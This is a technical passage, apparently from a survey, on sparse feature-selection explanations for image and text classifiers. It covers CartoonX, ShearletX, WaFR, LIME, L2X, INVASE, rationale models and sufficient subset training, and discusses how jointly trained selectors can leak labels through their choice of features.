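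The next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If its input has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of its output is

σφ(μ/σ) + μF(μ/σ)

where φ and F are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The output is no longer normal, but the method treats it as normal with that mean and variance and moves on to the next layer. A second version tracks some of the correlations between neurons as well.

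Macdonald and colleagues tested both versions on handwritten digits, using a 99% accurate network, and on STL-10, which contains photographs in ten classes, using a 93.5% accurate one. For 50 images from each set, they started from random noise and restored the highest-ranked pixels first, averaging over 512 random fillings for each digit and 64 for each photograph. On the digits, distortion fell faster than with any of seven other methods. On the photographs it also fell fastest at first, but some other methods did better once more pixels were restored. The test measures the same quantity that the method minimises, so it mainly confirms that the approximations work.

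### What a wavelet coefficient describes

Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 9, 7, 2 and 2. The simplest wavelets, named after Alfréd Haar, describe this row with four other numbers:

- an average of 5
- a coarse difference of 3, because the left half is 3 above the average and the right half 3 below it
- a fine difference of 1 within the left pair
- a fine difference of 0 within the right pair

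Adding and subtracting these numbers recovers the pixels exactly. For example, 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Setting the left fine difference to zero gives the row 8, 8, 2, 2, which keeps the edge in the middle but loses the texture on the left. Setting the coarse difference to zero instead gives 6, 4, 5, 5, which keeps the texture but loses the edge.

In two dimensions, each scale has separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Fine coefficients are close to zero in smooth areas and large near edges. Most photographs are mostly smooth areas separated by edges, so a small share of the coefficients describes them well. Image compression also uses this.

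### CartoonX

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) applies the rate-distortion objective to these coefficients. Its method, CartoonX, starts with a mask that keeps every coefficient. At each step it draws 64 sets of random coefficients, mixes them with the originals according to the mask, and inverts the transform to get 64 images. It runs the classifier on these images, measures the distortion, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent. The random coefficients have a separate mean and spread for each scale. After 2,000 steps, CartoonX multiplies the mask by the coefficients of a greyscale copy of the image and inverts the transform.

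Selecting wavelet coefficients produces a simplified picture instead of a heatmap. For a photograph labelled "sports car", the simplified picture blurred out the dogs and another vehicle. The classifier had mislabelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the simplified picture he seems to be holding a baby. This suggests a plausible cause for the error, but a person has to supply that interpretation, and the method does not test it.

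Kolek and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet photographs, kept the highest-ranked coefficients or pixels, and randomised the rest. Distortion fell fastest for CartoonX, the wavelet method, when few components were kept. CartoonX also had lower distortion and a sparser mask than the pixel version at every λ they compared. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same advantage in a plot of individual images.

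Selecting wavelet coefficients instead of pixels changes the noise as well as the features. Noise matched to each scale might disturb a classifier less than random pixel noise does, which would favour the wavelet masks. This is less likely because, in a control, keeping random wavelet coefficients was no more efficient than keeping random pixels. A harder baseline would be to keep the largest coefficients, as image compression does, without using the classifier.

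### Is a sparse set of coefficients a small explanation?

The main objection to CartoonX is that one coefficient can affect many pixels. In a 256 by 256 image with five scales of Haar wavelets, a coefficient at the finest scale affects 4 pixels and one at the coarsest scale affects 1,024, yet the ℓ1 penalty is the same for both. The 64 coarsest averages, 0.1% of all coefficients, are enough to show a blurred version of the entire image. An explanation can therefore use very few wavelet coefficients without ruling out any part of the image.

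Kolek and colleagues warn that CartoonX can mark a large blurry region as relevant using few wavelet coefficients, but needs many to mark a large sharp one. Sharp detail in the final picture is therefore better evidence of relevance than a blurry patch. They add that a black area may be relevant if it was already black in the original image.

The group's next method makes the picture itself sparse. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, maximise

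E[class probability] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖explanation in pixels‖₁

The last term adds up the absolute pixel values of the explanation, so blurry areas, which previously added almost nothing to the penalty, now increase it. Adding this term to the wavelet method with no other changes, a version called WaveletX, removed most of the unexplained blur. The drawbacks are that the term requires choosing a second penalty weight and favors dark areas, since a dark region adds less to the sum than a bright one of the same size.

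Their main method, ShearletX, also replaces the wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated patterns at many angles. Representing a long slanted edge takes many wavelets but few shearlets. However, a 256 by 256 image has 49 shearlet coefficients for every pixel in each colour channel. Even when all three channels share one mask, that mask has about 3.2 million values to optimize. An explanation took 54 seconds, compared with 8 for WaveletX and 12 for extremal perturbations.

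### Artefacts and the choice of basis

Kolek and colleagues also introduced a measure of explanation artefacts, the hallucination score:

edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image / edge pixels in the image

A score of 0.2 means that the artificial edges amount to 20% of the original ones. On 500 ImageNet photographs, pixel masks without a smoothness rule scored extremely high, and one produced an artificial barn. Extremal perturbations scored almost zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored somewhat higher, but far below the pixel masks without a smoothness rule. At scores around 0.01, very few artificial edges are visible.

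A theorem supports this result for images of unlimited resolution, where an edge appears as coefficients that shrink slowly at finer scales. A mask can only make coefficients smaller, so it cannot produce an edge where there was none. Real images have a limited number of scales, so the guarantee is only approximate for them. For example, the smooth ramp 2, 4, 6, 8 has Haar fine differences of −1 and −1. Removing them gives 3, 3, 7, 7, which jumps by 4 in the middle, where the original rose by 2.

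The choice of wavelet affects what the viewer sees. CartoonX produced consistent pictures with most of the wavelet families tested, but Haar wavelets produced large square blocks. A viewer who didn't know the blocks came from the wavelet might mistake them for something the classifier had detected.

The hallucination score also misses false objects made of real edges. In one CartoonX example, the classifier labeled a photograph of a dog on a leopard-patterned chair "Egyptian cat". The explanation joined the dog's head to parts of the chair, forming what looked like a cat. This resemblance may well be why the classifier failed, but the same process could assemble a convincing object that played no part in the prediction. The score would still be zero if every edge came from the photograph.

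ShearletX did better than both WaveletX and extremal perturbations on a second measure, which divides the share of class probability retained by the share of image information retained. This ratio is not enough on its own, because an explanation that keeps all of the probability with 20% of the information scores 5, and so does one that keeps half of the probability with 10%.

More recent work has applied wavelets to other kinds of explanation. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) takes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each wavelet coefficient and extends the approach to audio and three-dimensional data. The paper argues that pixels are poorly suited to explaining what a model detects in an image.

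### From LIME to very large images

CartoonX and ShearletX need the classifier's gradients, while sparse regression needs only the classifier's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced this approach with LIME, which Telnoff and colleagues later used on scanned pages. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. At most K of the model's weights can be non-zero, and K was 10 in the paper's photographic example. LIME picks the K features with the lasso, then refits their weights by ordinary least squares to undo the shrinkage caused by the ℓ1 penalty.

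Suppose we fit LIME to the toy classifier's predicted class on all 16 on-off inputs, weighted equally. The fitted weights are 0.75 for feature 1, 0.25 each for features 2 and 3, and 0 for feature 4. With K = 2, LIME would return feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3, although {1} is already sufficient. The limit K keeps the explanation short, but the objective does not require a minimal sufficient set.

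Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. No selection of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and a linear model may fit badly even close to the input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise warns that the fitted model can be very different from the network.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, combine sparse regression with wavelets in a method called WaFR. It divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. To make each random mask, it enlarges and smooths a 7 by 7 grid of coin flips and then rounds the result to zeros and ones. Neighbouring patches therefore tend to appear or disappear together. Removed patches take their average colour. The regression estimates the effect of every patch as

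s = 2γ + Ψᵀβ

where γ has one entry per patch, β has one entry per Haar pattern on the grid, and Ψ contains those patterns. The penalty is λ(‖γ‖₁ + ‖β‖₁), so the regression can use whichever description is cheaper. An effect of 1 in a single patch costs 0.5 through γ (leaving out the factor λ) and about 2.9 through the Haar patterns. An equal effect of 1 in all 256 patches costs 128 through γ and only 16 through one Haar coefficient.

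A patch of a very large image may contain thousands of pixels, so WaFR first searches the image. It removes each square of a 4 by 4 grid in turn, splits the squares that matter most into quarters, and repeats this until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide. Regression on 127 random masks then ranks the rest of the image. If one square needs splitting at each level, an image 8,192 pixels wide takes 176 runs of the classifier in total. Testing every 8-pixel square separately would take over a million runs.

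Danese and colleagues compared WaFR with 12 other methods that use only the classifier's outputs. The data included 100 photographs of defective products from VisA, 92 from Real-IAD, and CAMELYON16 microscope slides of lymph nodes, with up to 5.5 billion pixels per slide. The first three columns of the table give the share of positive importance that falls within the box around the labelled defect or tumour. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a tumour patch above a nearby patch without tumour.

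| Method | VisA | Real-IAD | CAMELYON16 crops | CAMELYON16 whole slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.237 | 0.298 | 0.120 | 0.625 |
| LIME | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.744 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.377 | 0.745 | 0.244 | 0.736 |
| h-Shap | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.185 | 0.922 |
| WaFR | 0.648 | 0.895 | 0.220 | 0.949 |

PartitionSHAP and h-Shap also divide the image into smaller and smaller parts. WaFR needed a median of 176 runs per slide, while h-Shap needed 27,968 on the one slide used for timing. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, located tumours better than WaFR did.

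The first three columns favour WaFR somewhat, because when its search succeeds it gives positive importance only to the small squares it finds. When Danese and colleagues restored the regression's values outside those squares, the scores fell to 0.620 on VisA and 0.865 on Real-IAD, which were still the highest of any method.

Most of this success comes from the search. Removing it lowered the VisA score in the ablation test from 0.668 to 0.246, while removing the Haar terms from the regression did not change the score. The Haar terms helped more on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where there is no search, raising the insertion score from 0.667 to 0.690 with 127 masks and ResNet-50. But shuffling the positions of the patches within the Haar patterns, which destroys their spatial meaning, still gave 0.683, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on the patterns matching the layout of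 the image.

WaFR also adds a small non-sparse term to the regression result to break ties between patches with equal weights. The final map ranks the whole image, so a user who wants a short explanation still has to choose a cutoff.

WaFR's search can fail when evidence is repeated. If an image contains four copies of a pattern and any one is enough for the prediction, removing one copy changes little, so the search may never examine that area closely. In one such test, WaFR found only one of the four copies. A search for a smallest sufficient set would also return just one.

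## How is a classifier trained to select its own few features?

WaFR, CartoonX and most of the other methods described so far search for a small explanation after training. The alternative is to train a classifier that selects a few features as part of making each prediction. P2P does this for images, but earlier work did it for text and tables.

The usual design has two networks. A selector reads the whole input and produces a mask m, and a predictor receives only the features that the mask keeps. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average of

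−log q(y | x_m) + λ|m|

where y is the target class, q(y | x_m) is the probability that the predictor gives it after seeing the masked input, and |m| is the number of selected features. The first term is the prediction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. After training, the selector can explain a new input in a single pass, with no search.

The toy classifier shows how the two terms interact. It takes four yes-or-no features and predicts the positive class if feature 1 is present, or if features 2 and 3 both are. Suppose that all 16 inputs are equally common, the predictor gives the correct probability for the values it receives, and logarithms are to base 2. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has an error of 0 if the selector keeps {1}. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) has an error of 0 with {2, 3}, 0.42 with {2} and 0.68 with nothing. If λ is 0.2, the best selections are {1} for the first input and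 {2, 3} for the second, with totals of 0.2 and 0.4. If λ is 0.4, keeping {2, 3} would give a total of 0.8, so the best choice for the second input is to keep nothing, which gives a total of 0.68.

### L2X and INVASE

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, fix the number of selected features in advance. Their method, L2X, looks for the k features with the highest mutual information with a classifier's output, which means that knowing their values removes the most uncertainty about that output. They proved that this amounts to choosing, for each input, the k features that minimise the expected value of

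log 1/P(Y | x_S)

where Y is the classifier's output and x_S holds the values of the selected features. This is the prediction error from the toy example.

For a real network, P(Y | x_S) is unknown, because computing it would require averaging the network's output over every realistic way to fill in the unselected features. L2X replaces it with a second network that receives the selected features, with zeros in place of the rest. The second network's average error cannot be lower than the average error with the true probabilities, so reducing that network's error raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

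L2X selects features with the concrete relaxation described earlier. It draws k soft samples and gives each feature its largest value across them. Two draws can select the same feature, so the result contains at most k features. After training, L2X stops sampling and reports the k features that the selector weights most highly.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X kept ten. When the original network received only those ten words, with zeros in place of the others, it predicted the same class as before for 90.8% of reviews. Crowdworkers who saw the ten words agreed with the network's label 84.4% of the time. For a different network, keeping a single sentence preserved about 85% of the predictions.

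The fixed k is a drawback when some inputs need more features than others. With k = 2, L2X would have to add an irrelevant feature to {1} for the toy input (1, 1, 1, 1). With k = 1, it could keep only feature 2 or feature 3 of (0, 1, 1, 0), and the positive class would be just 75% likely.

*INVASE* (Yoon et al., 2019) lets the number of selected features vary. It gives each feature its own probability of selection and adds λ to the loss for each feature selected. Because the mask is a random draw of zeros and ones, the selector is trained with a score-function estimator. To reduce the estimator's noise, INVASE trains a third network that predicts from the complete input, and subtracts this network's error from the predictor's. If the predictor's error is 0.5 and the third network's is 0.3, the selector's training signal is 0.2 plus the penalty. The signal therefore depends less on how hard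 the input is to classify even with all its features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the subtraction does not change which selector and predictor are best.

Ellinson and colleagues recently compared these methods with their own, Hide&Seek, on synthetic data. In three of their datasets, the sign of one feature determines which other features affect the label. In these datasets, INVASE found 83% to 90% of the relevant features, L2X 44% to 53%, and Hide&Seek 97% to 99%. L2X's fixed k doesn't explain all of its misses, because in one dataset every input has exactly five relevant features and L2X could select five, yet it found only 53% of them. Implementation may matter too, because L2X also did badly on a simple product of two features, although Chen and colleagues had found it among the best methods on a very similar problem. Nearly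 all of INVASE's misses involved the feature that determines which others matter. This is a symptom of leakage, which the next section explains.

The ranking is less clear on correlated data. Ellinson and colleagues generated artificial labels from the records of 30,000 credit card customers, so they knew which features were relevant. Hide&Seek had the highest F1 score on the three problems where the relevant features vary between customers. But on a problem where the labels depend on the squares of the same four features for every customer, Hide&Seek scored 67 and INVASE scored 100. The two methods predicted real defaults equally well.

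Breast cancer data provide a rough check against outside knowledge. Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X (a method designed to prevent leakage) all gave the highest average importance to the genes ESR1 and CCNB2, which both have established links to the disease. Neither gene was among L2X's top ten.

### Selecting words and sentences

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, pioneered the two-network design for text. They trained it to predict the star ratings in beer reviews, using the loss

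(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if not. The last term is the fused penalty, which favours phrases. With their setting of λ₂ = 2λ₁, one phrase of six words in the middle of a review costs 10λ₁, while six scattered words cost 30λ₁. No one tells the selector which words are good rationales. It samples a few selections for each review and learns from their losses through a score-function estimator.

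To check the rationales, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about, such as the beer's look or smell. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence on the right topic. Each method selected 13% or 14% of the words for look, and 7% each for smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
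|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These figures depend partly on how Lei and colleagues prepared the data. A beer rated highly for its look is usually rated highly for its smell too, so a selector trained on all the reviews might choose words about smell when predicting the rating for look, without making its predictions any worse. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

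Bastings and colleagues changed the selector to draw each word's value from a Kumaraswamy distribution, stretched and clipped as described earlier. This distribution resembles the beta distribution but is easier to sample from. With both shape parameters at 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1, and the rest lie in between. The selector sets the two parameters separately for each word. Their own version of the older model scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% on the three topics, so most of the improvement probably comes from the new distribution rather than from other software details. The final selection can still include partly kept words, because a word gets an intermediate value if that is more likely than 0 or 1.

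Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select whole sentences and control their number with a prior. If the user expects about 10% of the sentences to matter, the prior probability π of selecting any sentence is 0.1. The penalty for a sentence that the selector keeps with probability θ is

θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

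which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. With π = 0.1 and natural logarithms, it is 0 at θ = 0.1, 0.51 at θ = 0.5 and 2.30 at θ = 1. A count penalty always pushes θ towards zero, whereas this one stops pushing at π.

The prior penalizes firm choices. For a text of ten sentences, keeping one for certain and dropping the other nine has a penalty of 3.25, while giving every sentence a 10% chance has a penalty of 0. Only the prediction error trains the selector to give some sentences higher probabilities than others. When the model is in use, it makes firm choices by keeping a fixed share π of each text's sentences, those with the highest probabilities.

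### What shorter input costs in accuracy

Paranjape and colleagues compared their model with one that reads the full text and one that reads only the sentences people had marked as evidence. All three used the language model BERT. The scores are weighted F1, an average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Task | Full text | Model's selection | Human selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
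| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Results of medical trials | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

Selecting sentences lowered the score by up to 7 points. The shorter input does not seem to be the cause, since the sentences that people marked as evidence (last column) gave better results than the full text on all five tasks. Some of this advantage is artificial, because the people marking the sentences knew the answer and their choices hint at it. Even so, the selector clearly misses useful sentences.

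The choice of sparsity term affects the score. On film reviews, a plain count penalty gave 78.6, and a penalty that applied only above the target share gave 81.8. Giving the selector human selections for a quarter of the training texts raised the score to 88.8 for fact-checking and 66.4 for reading comprehension, almost the same as with full text. On film reviews it rose only to 85.4, well below the 91.0 with full text, although Paranjape and colleagues say that human selections close the gap.

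Selecting a few words can improve results on some tasks. Lei and colleagues also trained their model to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. A model that kept about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 53.0 for a model that read the full body of each question. However, the selector could also choose words from the question's title, and a model that read only the titles scored 60.0.

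In later work, LimitedInk lets users set the length of a rationale directly, and MaRC explains an already trained classifier without retraining it, so the classifier's accuracy is unaffected.

### Sparse attention

A classifier can also use its attention weights to select words, without a separate selector. An attention layer gives each word a weight and outputs the weighted average of the words' vectors. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into weights, makes the weights add up to 1 but never makes any of them exactly zero. Sparsemax, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced in 2016, can give some words a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts the same threshold from every word's score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to 1.

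For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Sparsemax uses a threshold of 0.4 and gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Sparsemax is soft thresholding with a λ that adapts to each input. It needs no random sampling, so ordinary gradient descent works, but the user cannot directly control how many words remain.

Treviso and Martins treat sparse attention as dynamic selection built into the classifier, but a zero weight may not remove a word's influence. In most language models, the vector for each word already contains information about its neighbours. In the phrase "not good", the word "not" can change the prediction through the vector for "good", even if its own weight is zero. Explanations taken from the sparse weights of a final layer don't guard against this, but Paranjape and colleagues do by applying the same mask in every attention layer of the predictor.

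### Sufficient subset training

In 2025, Bassan and colleagues proposed sufficient subset training (SST), which uses one network instead of two. SST gives a classifier an extra output with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with values of at least 0.5 form the set S. The network predicts from the complete input, and a second pass during training checks whether S alone would have been enough for that prediction.

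Each training step works as follows:

1. The network reads the full input x and returns class probabilities and a mask.
2. The method keeps the features in S and replaces the others according to a removal rule.
3. The same network reads this mixed input and predicts again.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss with three terms.

The loss is

L_pred + λL_faith + ξ‖mask‖₁

L_pred is the ordinary error on the true label. L_faith is the error of the second prediction measured against the class predicted in the first pass, so it is low when S preserves that prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. The last term is an ℓ1 penalty on the mask. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments and tuned ξ.

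The removal rule in step 2 determines what kind of sufficiency the network learns. The rule can be a fixed baseline, random replacement or worst-case replacement. Worst-case replacement takes ten gradient steps that move the unselected features towards values that increase the classifier's error, while keeping every feature within a distance ε of its original value.

Bassan and colleagues argue that SST avoids a long search for a small sufficient set in a trained network, because it produces each set in one pass. They also argue that it avoids testing candidate sets on out-of-distribution inputs, because it trains the network on the mixed inputs. However, SST doesn't guarantee that the sets are the smallest possible or even sufficient.

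For images, they used attacks with ε = 0.12 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Robust faithfulness is the percentage of test images for which S still preserves the prediction under such an attack. They compared SST with three methods applied to ordinary networks: Anchors (which uses random replacement), SIS (Carter and colleagues' method), and a gradient search based on the work of Fong and Vedaldi. Each table cell gives the percentage of the input kept, followed by robust faithfulness.

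| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 / 97.51 | 20.88 / 86.47 | 20.29 / 88.94 |
| SIS | 2.35 / 98.08 | 0.87 / 84.64 | 0.15 / 77.32 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 / 97.56 | 60.70 / 92.41 | 78.97 / 90.92 |
| SST | 1.42 / 99.28 | 12.99 / 90.43 | 0.46 / 80.88 |

SST had both the smallest and the most faithful sets only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, SIS found smaller sets, and the other two methods found more faithful ones. SST was 0.15 points more accurate than an ordinary network on MNIST, but 1.96 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points less accurate on ImageNet.

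SST's clearest advantage is that it explains an image in less than a thousandth of a second, while SIS took more than four minutes per image on ImageNet. Training is slower, at about 80 hours for ImageNet instead of 21. If the hardware is comparable, SIS could explain about 800 images in the extra 59 hours, so SST saves time overall for anyone who needs explanations for many thousands.

### How much do SST's small sets explain?

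A set that covers 0.46% of a photograph may be a less precise explanation than its size suggests, because the attack in this test can change each pixel outside the set by at most 0.12, which leaves the photograph recognisable. If a network is stable under such small changes, the empty set is already sufficient, as in the toy classifier when features could move by only 0.5.

SST probably makes networks more stable in this way. Training on attacked inputs is a standard method for making a network resist small changes, and with sets this small, SST attacks over 99% of the pixels. A small, faithful set may therefore reflect the network's general stability more than the importance of the selected pixels. Testing the empty set, or random sets of the same size, would show how much the selection contributes. Measured robust faithfulness is also optimistic, because a ten-step attack can miss a change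 that would alter the prediction.

The results vary greatly with the removal rule. When Bassan and colleagues took the small MNIST sets from the attack-trained network and set all other pixels to zero, only 11.82% of the sets preserved the prediction, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. A network trained for the zero baseline preserved the prediction for 96.52% of its sets, but it kept 23.69% of the pixels and its accuracy fell by 1.26 points. That share of pixels more realistically indicates how much of a digit the classifier needs when the rest is missing.

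On CIFAR-10, the sets for a zero baseline covered 50.8% of the image and preserved 89.77% of predictions. With random values from the full range, they covered 50.75% and preserved only 15.95%. Robust faithfulness also fell under stronger attacks, from 99.31% to 68.05% as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.5. Over the same range, the sets grew from 10.2% to 31.99% of the image, and accuracy ended 14 points below that of the ordinary network.

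On MNIST with a zero baseline, Bassan and colleagues found that a larger ξ produced smaller, less faithful sets. But as ξ approached zero, the set size settled at 50% of the image instead of growing to 100%. They attribute this to the mask values starting near the threshold of 0.5, so that about half of the pixels pass it at random. A random half is probably enough to preserve the prediction, in which case training would change the mask little.

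The formula for L_faith suggests a further explanation, because it contains the selected set but not the soft mask values, and a hard threshold passes no gradient back to those values. If the software follows the formula, L_faith can train the network to recognise the class from whatever the mask selects, but it cannot directly train the mask output in which features to select. A set size close to 50%, as on CIFAR-10, would then be a warning sign that the mask has learned very little.

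Some text results are also close to 50%. Bassan and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each row below gives faithfulness under the removal rule used in training.

| Dataset and removal rule | Input kept (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, mask token | 28.96 | 98.05 | −0.89 |
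| IMDB, random words | 49.70 | 95.67 | −0.87 |
| SNLI, mask token | 39.00 | 95.88 | −0.32 |
| SNLI, random words | 53.69 | 95.35 | −0.61 |

The sets are much larger than those for images. Bassan and colleagues suggest that random words are a harder test than mask tokens because they can introduce evidence for another class. The comparison with images is also uneven because these rules replace whole words, while the image attacks change pixels only slightly.

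On SNLI, SST is far more faithful than SIS, which preserved only 49.29% of predictions with the mask token. On IMDB, SST has little advantage apart from speed. SIS took about 15 seconds per review, but it preserved 97.89% of an ordinary network's predictions with 22.57% of the words, fewer than SST needed.

Again, sets that were faithful under one removal rule were not necessarily faithful under another. When the model was trained with the mask token, its SNLI sets preserved only 44.81% of predictions after random words replaced the omitted ones, and guessing among three classes would give about 33%. SST's sets are useful only if the removal rule suits the question, and a user has to choose that rule before training.

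### Which model does the explanation describe?

An explanation produced after training describes the trained network. When feature selection is part of training, it is less obvious which model the selected features explain, and the answer differs between methods.

L2X uses an existing classifier's outputs as targets, so *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) classifies it as a post-hoc method, one that explains a model after it has been trained. But Covert and colleagues note that L2X also trains a surrogate, a second model that imitates the original using only the selected features. A selection could work well for the surrogate but not for the original. Chen and colleagues checked for this by giving the original network only the ten selected words, which changed its prediction for about 9% of reviews. Some of those changes may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than a bad selection.

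A rationale model trained on true labels explains its own prediction rather than that of an earlier classifier. Its predictor cannot use the values of words it never receives, so the rationale is tied more closely to the prediction than an L2X explanation is to the original classifier. This applies only to the predictor, however. The selector reads the whole text, and the rationale does not show why it chose those words. For example, the selector might decide from a sarcastic opening sentence that a review is negative, then pass on only the word "boring".

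SST predicts from the complete input, so its mask describes the network without limiting what the network can use. This description can be wrong, and on ImageNet about 19% of the sets failed even under small attacks. A user can test the set for a particular image under the chosen removal rule.

SST also explains a different network from the one ordinary training would have produced. This complicates the comparison with Anchors and SIS, which explained networks trained in the ordinary way. SST's sets may be smaller because it selects features better or because its networks need fewer of them. Running Anchors and SIS on the SST-trained networks would help separate these two causes.

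The change in accuracy does not show how many individual predictions differ, since two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. A hospital that used an ordinary classifier last year therefore cannot train an SST version now and use its masks to justify last year's diagnoses. It could train the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, as L2X does, and report how often the two agree. But even when both networks predict the same class, they may do so for different reasons.

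## Can the choice of features give away the answer?

A selector and a predictor that train together can reach a low loss without finding the important features. With images of handwritten digits, for example, the selector reads the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and then keep a single pixel whose position stands for the class, such as one corner for 0 and another for 1. The predictor receives only that pixel, but during training it learns which position goes with which digit, so the pixel's brightness doesn't matter. This is leakage, meaning that information about the label passes through the choice of features rather than their values.

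Jethani and colleagues found this behaviour in L2X, which selects a fixed number of features. When they limited it to selecting one of the 784 pixels in each image, it still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

The toy classifier shows why training rewards such a code. If removed features can take any yes-or-no value, the smallest sufficient sets contain one feature for the eight inputs with feature 1 and two features for the other eight. The average is 1.5 features, which gives a penalty of 0.30 when λ is 0.2. A selector could instead keep feature 4, which never affects the class, for the six negative inputs and keep nothing for the ten positive ones. The predictor would still make no errors, and the average would fall to 0.375 features and the penalty to 0.075.

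### What joint training rewards

Jethani and colleagues proved two lemmas about the best solutions that joint training can reach. In one, the input fully determines the label and the penalty grows with every selected feature. If the number of classes K is at most the number of features D, the best selector and predictor then keep at most one feature per input.

The proof relies on the number of masks that keep at most one feature. There are 1 + D of these, so each class can have its own mask. The predictor can then determine the class from the mask without error, and keeping more features would only increase the penalty.

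The same counting argument applies when labels are uncertain and the predictor should output probabilities. An image with 784 pixels has 307,721 possible masks that keep at most two pixels. There are only 92,378 ways to divide 100% among ten digits in steps of 10%, so the choice of at most two pixels can encode any set of probabilities rounded this way.

The other lemma concerns features that only determine which rule applies, which later work calls switch features. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are the most useful, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

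Let S be the features used by the rule that applies to an input, and T the switch features that lead to that rule. If every rule uses a different S, the predictor can tell which rule applies from the selected set alone. Keeping S therefore gives the same prediction error as keeping both S and T, but it lowers the objective by

λ(E[R(|S ∪ T|)] − E[R(|S|)]) > 0

where R is the sparsity penalty and E is the average over inputs. The best solution leaves troponin out of every explanation, although it matters for every patient.

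### Training the predictor on random masks

A predictor cannot learn the selector's code if it never trains on the selector's masks. Jethani and colleagues use this idea in EVAL-X, a test for selections that a method has already made. EVAL-X trains a new predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5, whatever the input. These masks carry no information about the label, so the best the predictor can do is to learn the true probability of each class given the values it sees. (Retraining a predictor on the selector's own masks would not expose a code, because the new predictor could learn it too.)

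In the toy example, EVAL-X would give a 62.5% probability of the positive class whether it received feature 4 or nothing. It would therefore label every input positive, and the code's accuracy would fall from 100% to 62.5%.

REAL-X applies the same idea during training. Its predictor is trained only on randomly masked inputs, while its selector learns to choose a few features from which the predictor can predict well. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains the predictor and selector jointly. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly. A network given the full image reached 97.8%.

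| Method | With its own predictor | Under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Given only the pixels that L2X selects, EVAL-X identifies digits only slightly more accurately than random guessing among the ten. BASE-X identified some 1s and 7s by keeping few pixels or none. BASE-X and REAL-X use the same optimisation method, so the 30-point gap between them is good evidence that random masks cause the difference.

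The middle scores are harder to interpret. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 350, so EVAL-X isn't trained on very small selections. Some of the lost accuracy may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than leakage. L2X's selections must still leak the answer, since no single pixel identifies a digit, but unfamiliar inputs could have lowered the other scores. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that the same problem weakens REAL-X's own predictions when it selects very few features.

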